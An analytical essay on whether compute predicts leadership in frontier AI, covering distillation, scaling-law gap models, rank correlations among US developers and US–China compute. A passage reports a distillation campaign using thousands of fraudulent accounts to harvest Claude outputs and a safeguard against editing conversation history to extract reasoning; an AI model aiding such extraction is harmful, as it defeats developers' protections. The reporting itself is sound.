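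Epoch AI considers three routes for a developer with less compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods offers much chance of taking the lead, because the other two require a leader to learn from. On any of these routes, the developer narrows the gap only if it gains more than rivals with more compute do. If a new method makes everybody's training three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

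### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, invented a way for models to use less memory on long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Small developers can also take more risks. A small developer might lose $5 million if an unusual design fails in a training run. A leader that tried the same design at full scale could lose a hundred times as much, so it may prefer a design that has worked before.

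Epoch AI thinks the leaders' advantages probably outweigh this. The leaders can run more experiments and test whether a method still works at large scale. Some methods, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The leaders also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living.

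Developers with more compute also have a better record of inventing new methods. Researchers at Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Their chips may not be the reason, since rich companies also attract talented researchers. But this record gives little support to the idea that scarcity makes developers more inventive overall.

### Copying the leaders' methods

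A developer that copies a method avoids much of the work of discovering it. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because researchers can then focus on an approach they know can work. For example, a small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, they had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimates it took about half as much compute to train.

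A more famous case is DeepSeek-R1, one of several reasoning models that other developers built within months of OpenAI announcing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. DeepSeek seems to have nearly made up for this gap, since R1 scores only three points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

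That comparison probably makes DeepSeek look better than it should. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o with little extra compute, and neither figure includes the compute used for experiments. The timing was also unusually good for DeepSeek, which built R1 when reasoning training still offered early gains for little compute. Developers can't count on a breakthrough like reasoning training every year, and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, made that one first.

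Copying also takes time. Even if a developer learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a new model, it might still need three months to train its own version, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from doing their own research.

Rich developers copy too. They read DeepSeek's papers and hire researchers from universities that have hardly any compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this hearsay is true, one of OpenAI's richest rivals was among the quickest to copy o1.

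### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more clearly. The stronger model's outputs pass on some of the benefit of the compute used to train it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute". A company that has money but can't get enough chips can pay for a rival's outputs, which is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

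DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The table gives the scores of R1 and some of these smaller models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
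| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half its score on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation gave the same MATH score with at least a hundred times less pre-training compute, but the same GPQA score with only several times less. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the saving.

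There is less evidence about general ability. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of the reason. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. On some benchmarks, however, GPT-5-mini is much worse. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

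Some developers have distilled rivals' models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3.

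Sources disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, a claim that also helps its case for export controls. The number of exchanges shows that the companies valued Claude's answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

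Reinforcement learning limits what distillation can do, because a developer has to generate attempts with its own model and can't substitute another model's answers. A rival's answers help mainly by giving the model a good start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that a developer can do without even this help. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without starter examples, and the model still learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

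Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. He adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. If he is right, developers with less compute would be hurt less if they could no longer distill the leaders' models, but they would also be losing their best substitute for chips as distillation becomes less useful.

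Leading developers are trying to stop those with less compute from distilling their models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that the American government is also clamping down on tactics Chinese developers have relied on. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that distillation is hard to stop completely because a developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A leader could keep its best model private, but it would then lose the revenue from selling access.

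A distilled model can occasionally beat its teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A Chinese developer could conceivably distill an American model and overtake it by adding enough good training of its own. But researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Qwen model on answers from o1, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

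### Are the three routes enough?

Epoch AI doubts that new methods, copying and distillation can together make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It expects new methods to help developers with more compute at least as much as those with less, and it thinks each group copies the other. Most of the catching up would therefore have to come from distillation. If distillation let a developer manage with a third of the compute, a tenfold gap would in effect shrink to a little over threefold.

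This estimate depends on a handful of models and some guesses about their size, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The argument about who gains most from each route is more convincing than the numbers, but it mainly concerns staying at the frontier and is little help in predicting which of several companies with ample compute will lead.

### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

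Training gets cheaper every year as hardware and methods improve. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps everyone, including the biggest spenders.

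In one thought experiment, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some new capability. As training becomes more efficient, the investor can build it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't yet afford to build. The investor gets each capability first, although every capability eventually spreads to everyone.

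This example assumes that budgets don't change and everyone has the same methods. But spending on AI training rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI explained GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Both changes widen the leaders' advantage. Open-weight models reduce it, because people can use them without paying to train them.

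The leaders can still lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a billion dollars on it now would gain almost nothing. If most valuable abilities are like this, developers who always spend less will still catch up eventually.

### A gap that grows and then shrinks

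Gundlach and colleagues make this argument mathematically. They compare a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by *g*ᵢ = 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives *g*ₕ = 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better methods, which make each operation *g*ₐ = 2.8 times as effective. By the scaling law, the difference between their losses after *t* years is

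gap = *A*[(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)^*t* · *C*₀]^(−*α*) − *A*[(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ)^*t* · *C*₀]^(−*α*)

*C*₀ is the 10^20 FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start. The small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. With the Chinchilla values for *A* and *α*, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the small developer's | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
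|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 times | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because its effective compute grows much faster. Later it has little reducible loss left to remove, while the small developer still has plenty, so the gap shrinks. It is widest at

*t* = ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)] / (*α* ln *g*ᵢ)

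With *α* = 0.155, this is ln(2.64/1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27), or about 3.3 years. The result is the same for a small budget of any size, counting from when that budget was last enough to train a frontier model. For $1,000 that was around 2017, so the gap should have peaked around 2020.

The date of the turning point is sensitive to the exponent. With OpenAI's older value of 0.057, it comes after about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues round it to ten). In their evidence from real models, those that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best models quickly, but the gap seemed to be constant or growing when they compared models by number of parameters.

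A shrinking gap in loss may not mean that the small developer is catching up. After ten years, the gap is less than half its peak, but the small developer's reducible loss is seven times the leader's, up from about twice when the gap peaked. Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters more.

### Test scores and task lengths

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all the researchers behind the original argument, returned to this problem in 2026. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a slow-growing and a fast-growing developer eventually closes, however different their growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. Both developers approach the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks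 towards zero.

For measures without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than ln(ln *C*), where *C* is effective compute (the proof also requires the measure to grow fairly regularly). ln(ln *C*) itself grows very slowly, rising by only 0.69 as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. On a measure that grew exactly this fast, the leader in the $1,000 example would end up with a constant advantage of 0.66. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which an index that combines many benchmarks rises in line with ln *C*. This is much faster than ln(ln *C*), so the leader's advantage on such an index would keep growing.

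Measuring models by the length of task they can complete can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing their test scores, even for the same models, because task length has no obvious ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues compare the frontier with a developer that keeps spending what GPT-4 cost to train. They use METR's long-run estimate that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months. On this trend, the small developer improves at about 55% of the frontier's speed. The table gives values calculated from their formulas.

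| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, frontier | Task length, small developer | Success on four-hour tasks, frontier | Success on four-hour tasks, small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

On four-hour tasks, the gap grows from 13 to 46 percentage points and then shrinks to 8. Measured in task length, it grows from less than an hour to nearly 14,000 hours. Which gap matters depends on the length of the tasks a customer needs done. Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised and don't offer them as forecasts.

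Their theorems also apply only to the long run. A gap that eventually closes may first grow for years, and it will close more slowly if the leaders keep their best methods secret. Some prizes, like the one in the all-pay auction, go to whoever is ahead, even if the lead is small.

Being first to AGI is a prize of this kind. If AGI is a fixed standard, such as the ability to do all the work of an AI researcher, developers with less compute should eventually reach it too, as long as methods and hardware keep improving, so the important question in a race is how much later they get there.

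### How long a compute gap lasts

A gap in compute can be converted into a gap in time. Suppose two developers' effective compute grows by the same factor *g* every year, and one has *R* times as much as the other. The one behind reaches the leader's present level after

ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, rounded from the rates that Fogelson and colleagues use. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute trails by ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, the follower's best model can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's can.

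If both developers stopped increasing their spending, their compute would grow only as hardware improved, by about 1.4 times a year. With methods still improving threefold, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold instead of twelvefold, and the same gap in compute would last longer:

| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lag if effective compute grows twelvefold a year | Lag if it grows 4.2-fold a year |
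|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 19 months |

If spending slowed, the follower's lag would grow unless it used the time to close the gap in compute. In the faster race, if distillation narrowed a tenfold gap to threefold, the lag would fall from 11 months to 5.

These figures assume that both developers have equally good methods and that capability depends only on effective compute. The lag would be longer if the leader had secret methods, and shorter if the follower had better methods. If the leader's compute kept growing faster than the follower's, the lag would increase every year.

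By the same arithmetic, a developer can overtake a rival with ten times its compute only if its methods are more than ten times as efficient. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the developer has to be about two years ahead in research and keep the rival from copying its findings. Against a rival with 1.5 times its compute, it would need to be just over four months ahead.

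## Have the companies with the most compute reached the frontier first?

OpenAI had almost 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from OpenAI. This single case could be due to chance, though, and companies with more compute might still tend to have better models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) allows a broader test because it estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The table lists these estimates with the best score each developer had achieved by 1 September 2026. DeepMind's figure is lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimates implied. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

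| Developer | Compute, millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Best model | ECI score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |
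| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |

If we compare only how the developers rank, we don't have to decide how many index points a given amount of compute should add.

| Developer | Rank by compute | Rank by ECI | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
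| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the squared differences into a number between −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, and 1, when they are the same. The squared differences add up to 8, so for *n* = 5 developers

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6

Developers with more compute tended to have better models. But there are only 120 ways to order five developers, and 21 of them give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high about one time in six.

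The compute ranking is also uncertain. If the estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, the probability that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%. Other values inside the 90% intervals could give a correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 1, although either extreme would require several estimates to be far off at once. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and it thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

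The top of the capability ranking is close to a tie. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in Epoch AI's table, but trailed it by 0.3 in an earlier edition. Scores change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. If OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.8. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. By that conversion, Fable 5 could complete tasks about 11% longer than GPT-5.5 Pro could, and nearly three times as long as Meta's best model could.

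Later results also look like a tie. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the two companies' best public models both scored about 174 in late November, after Epoch AI changed its method. In a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's newest release second that month. Safeguards further complicate the comparison. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refuses some questions or passes them to an older model. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count those answers.

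It seems fairest to treat OpenAI and Anthropic as level in September, with the other three roughly five or six months behind at the index's recent pace. On this reading, compute predicts the leader a little better than a correlation of 0.6 suggests, but DeepMind was still well behind Anthropic despite having more compute.

All five developers also have a lot of compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Epoch AI picked them because it believed they had the most. Comparing only these five could hide the effect of compute, just as comparing only professional basketball players could hide the effect of height. The highest score from any other developer outside China in Epoch AI's September table is 150, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Nvidia, which could presumably keep as many of its own chips as it liked, scores 143. This fits the claim that compute decides who can compete,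 though a company rich enough to buy huge amounts of compute can also afford researchers.

### Owning chips is a poor guide

The ranking changes if we count chips owned instead of chips used. Google and Meta then come first and second, followed by SpaceXAI, which had about 0.55 million H100-equivalents at its Colossus sites by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic owned so few chips that they tie for last. If we give both the average rank of 4.5, the correlation between ownership and the September scores is −0.67.

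Chip ownership is an imperfect measure of the compute a company uses for its AI models. Google and Meta use many of their chips for other businesses, and a chip's owner may not be the company using it. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s, and Epoch AI finds it plausible that Anthropic was using more than half of them. The only Amazon model in the September table is Nova Pro, from December 2024, which scores lower than the original GPT-4.

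Forecasters can make the same mistake. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks the same five companies on compute and puts Google first, xAI second, OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last, noting that the last two use "other people's compute". The average of its five rankings favours Google, but it picks Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because it gives more weight to talent and to the use of AI in research. The pick has held up well so far. But Epoch AI puts Anthropic third on compute, not last, so Anthropic's success is less surprising than FutureSearch's ranking implies.

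### Who has held the record

On any single date, one developer might have just released a model while another is about to. The history of the record covers three and a half years, and Epoch AI's September table gives each model's score and release date. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 17 models took the record.

| Developer | Records after GPT-4 | Days with the best model, 14 March 2023 to 1 September 2026 | Share of the time |
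|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 1,020 | 81% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 3% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Counting records exaggerates OpenAI's dominance. Eight of its 12 record-setting models beat another OpenAI model, sometimes by very little, as when GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. OpenAI took the lead back from a rival only four times. A company that releases many small improvements will collect more records than one that saves the same progress for a single large release.

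Days in the lead are a better measure, although OpenAI's total includes almost a year in which no other model matched GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that models since then have stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. It also counts 17 changes at the top, but it uses an earlier edition of the index, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held the record. Some of the margins are so small that recalculating the index can change which model holds the record.

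OpenAI has led for much longer than DeepMind, although the two have had similar amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's central estimates, DeepMind had about 9% more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 9% less a year later, yet it has held the record for only 39 days. If compute decided who led, they should have shared the lead much more evenly. Anthropic had half of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024 and has held the record for five times as long as DeepMind.

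The record also leaves out models that the public can't use. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and developers often keep their best models private for months. The table therefore shows who released the best model first, but another company may have built a better one earlier.

### Google before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google almost certainly owned far more AI chips than OpenAI was renting. Even so, Google's leaders came to see ChatGPT and similar products as an existential threat to their search business, according to Epoch AI. PaLM 2, Google's main model of May 2023, scores 115 on the index, 11 points below GPT-4. The first Google model in the table to beat GPT-4 is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, though the table doesn't include every Google model.

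The amount of compute each company owned clearly failed to predict the leader, but the amount allocated to language models may have predicted it. Google had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until they merged in 2023, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute each could use for language models. Epoch AI's estimates of DeepMind's compute begin in December 2023, too late to settle the question.

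### Meta's long slide

In July 2024, Meta was very close to the frontier. Its Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,000 H100s with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, scored one point below the record at the time. Nine months later, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, nearly 12 points below the record. Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that might have done better.

Meta had plenty of chips. It owned about 830,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said it would use to train frontier models. Epoch AI's central estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 248,000 for Meta's AI laboratory, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. Meta disclosed using only 32,000 H100s to train Behemoth, so it may not have used the full 100,000-chip cluster for any single model.

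The estimate of 248,000 has a 90% interval from 124,000 to 480,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a surprisingly small part of Meta's 2024 compute went to its laboratory, so Meta may have had less for Llama 4 than Anthropic had for Claude. Still, 100,000 H100s should have been enough to do better than Maverick, and I would need strong evidence about how Meta allocated its compute to attribute such a large gap to compute alone.

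Meta then hired a new team at enormous expense and roughly quadrupled the laboratory's compute during 2025. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored nearly 20 points more than Maverick, while the frontier rose by about 14 in the year between their releases. Because the new researchers and the compute arrived together, we can't tell which contributed more to Meta's recovery.

### Two training runs that mislead

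Grok 4 had the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released four weeks later, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it calls its estimates for both models speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower.

At the end of 2024, xAI had the smallest stock of compute of the five developers. It had the largest training run because it put so much of its compute into one model, Grok 4. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored only 0.6 points below the record and higher than any DeepMind or Anthropic model, a remarkable result for a company founded in 2023. This was better than xAI's compute stock would have suggested, but much worse than its training compute would have.

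Training compute is also the wrong measure for GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 though its final training run was probably smaller. A forecaster who followed the size of OpenAI's final runs might have expected a worse model. Following OpenAI's stock of compute, which grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, would have led them to expect a better one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. It had already given the model to selected partners to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos was very good at this work, though other AI tools may have contributed.

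The September table shows OpenAI in the lead throughout April and May, but it omits Mythos, so Anthropic may have reached the frontier before Fable 5 took the record in June. If so, it did this with about two thirds of the compute OpenAI had in December. However, a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being the most capable overall, and OpenAI may have had a better private model. Claude Mythos 5 is also hard to compare with other models, since outside evaluators could not test it because Anthropic didn't release it to the public.

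Kim had expected Anthropic to suffer for underestimating demand for compute. Anthropic ran short of capacity for its customers but still built one of the best models in the world. A company can have enough compute to develop its next model without having enough to serve everyone who wants the current one.

### Research compute is closer than total compute

OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic is smaller if we exclude the compute that serves customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates that it had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. If Anthropic already put two thirds of its compute into training, research and internal use in December 2025, as it did in early 2026, it had about 800,000 H100-equivalents for those purposes. OpenAI's lead would then be little more than 10% in research compute, compared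 with almost 50% in total compute.

DeepMind may have had the most research compute of the three. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind also pays less for its computing power, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for research. SemiAnalysis estimates that 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its AI compute serves the cloud business.

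These central estimates put DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic third, the reverse of their order on the September index. The estimates are too rough to show that research compute is a bad predictor. But if the three companies had similar amounts, something else must explain most of the difference between their models.

Even research compute may be a poor guide to how capable a developer's released models are. DeepMind's best model in September came from its Flash line of smaller, cheaper models, and the company hadn't released a more capable model from its larger Pro line since February. Its compute may have been going into models it had not yet released.

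### Does compute come before success?

A good model brings in money, and the money buys compute, so compute and model quality could be correlated even if compute did little to improve models. Comparing figures from different dates can help separate cause from effect. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI 384,000, Meta 248,000, Anthropic 209,000 and xAI 203,000.

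| Date of compute ranking | Date of capability ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | End of 2024 | 0.6 |
| End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 0.6 |
| End of 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.9 |
| End of 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 0.6 |
| End of 2025 | End of 2024 | 0.9 |

The last row compares the capability ranking at the end of 2024 with the compute ranking a year later. The best models at the end of 2024 came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, in that order. This order predicted who would have the most compute a year later better than 2024 compute predicted who would have the best models, as we would expect if success helps companies get more compute.

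A sample of five developers is too small to support much more than that suggestion. Meta, Anthropic and xAI had nearly the same amount of compute in 2024, and if Meta actually had the least, the correlation between compute in 2024 and capability in 2025 would also be 0.9. A lasting advantage, such as good management or investors' confidence, could also explain both compute and success.

Companies' stocks of compute change too quickly for any single date to be the right one for comparing them. During 2025, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold and xAI's about threefold. By mid-2026, Anthropic had added roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1 and expanding at an Amazon site in Indiana, which increased its December stock by 40%. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million for its own use after renting out Colossus 1, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta in December. It then agreed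 to rent Google chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s from October.

The compute that matters most for a model is what its developer had while working on it. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 in May, weeks before it released Fable 5, so those chips can't have contributed much to the model's development. A ranking from September would include compute that Anthropic got too late to help much with Fable 5, while the December ranking leaves out any compute it added in early 2026.

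### A threefold range of compute

In December 2025, OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the largest gap among the five developers. Mertens and colleagues found a much larger difference in efficiency, 41-fold, within a single company.

We can estimate how often the developer with more compute would win if efficiency varied this much. Suppose two developers each release one model, and the logarithm of each model's efficiency is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. A 41-fold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles gives log₁₀(efficiency) a standard deviation of 1.61/2.56 = 0.63. The difference between two draws then has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. If one developer has *R* times as much compute as the other, its chance of having more effective compute is

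Φ(log₁₀ *R* / 0.89)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last column repeats the calculation for a fivefold range, since leading developers' main models probably differ less than the full set of models that Mertens and colleagues studied.

| Advantage in compute | Chance of winning, 41-fold range in efficiency | Chance of winning, fivefold range |
|---|---|---|
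| 1.5 times (OpenAI over Anthropic) | 57% | 67% |
| 2.8 times (OpenAI over SpaceXAI) | 69% | 88% |
| 10 times | 87% | More than 99% |
| 100 times | 99% | More than 99% |

With the 41-fold range, OpenAI would have the most effective compute a little under 30% of the time, compared with 20% if all five developers had equal compute. But OpenAI has held the record 81% of the time since GPT-4. Part of the difference may be because it releases many models and needs only one of them to be the best. It may also have had consistently better methods, a possibility the calculation excludes because it assumes independent draws.

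A developer with ten times as much compute would usually win even with the wider range. None of the five companies had close to that advantage over another, so compute could help explain why they were near the frontier but could not show which of them would lead.

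## Does the American lead in compute predict a lead over China?

The United States has roughly six to sixteen times as much compute as China, depending on what one counts. This gap is much larger than the gaps among the leading American developers. American models are ahead, as the gap in compute would predict, but only by about half a year.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Spending gives similar ratios. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend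 $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion.

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, counted compute rented abroad along with Chinese-made, imported and smuggled chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the IFP's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented. Any such figure is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

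IFP also estimates that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies this ratio to all AI compute, which is hard to reconcile with IFP's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China. That would give the US about 74 million, but the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the largest supplier, to produce about 23 million in 2026.

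Less is known about individual Chinese developers, and Epoch AI says it lacks the data to compare their compute budgets with American ones. The known projects are small. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is rated at about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, so the site would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about the same capacity, which is 7% of Colossus 2's.

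Alibaba and ByteDance have more money and want far more chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the two companies together applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so they applied for about two thirds of OpenAI's 2025 total.

### How far behind Chinese models are

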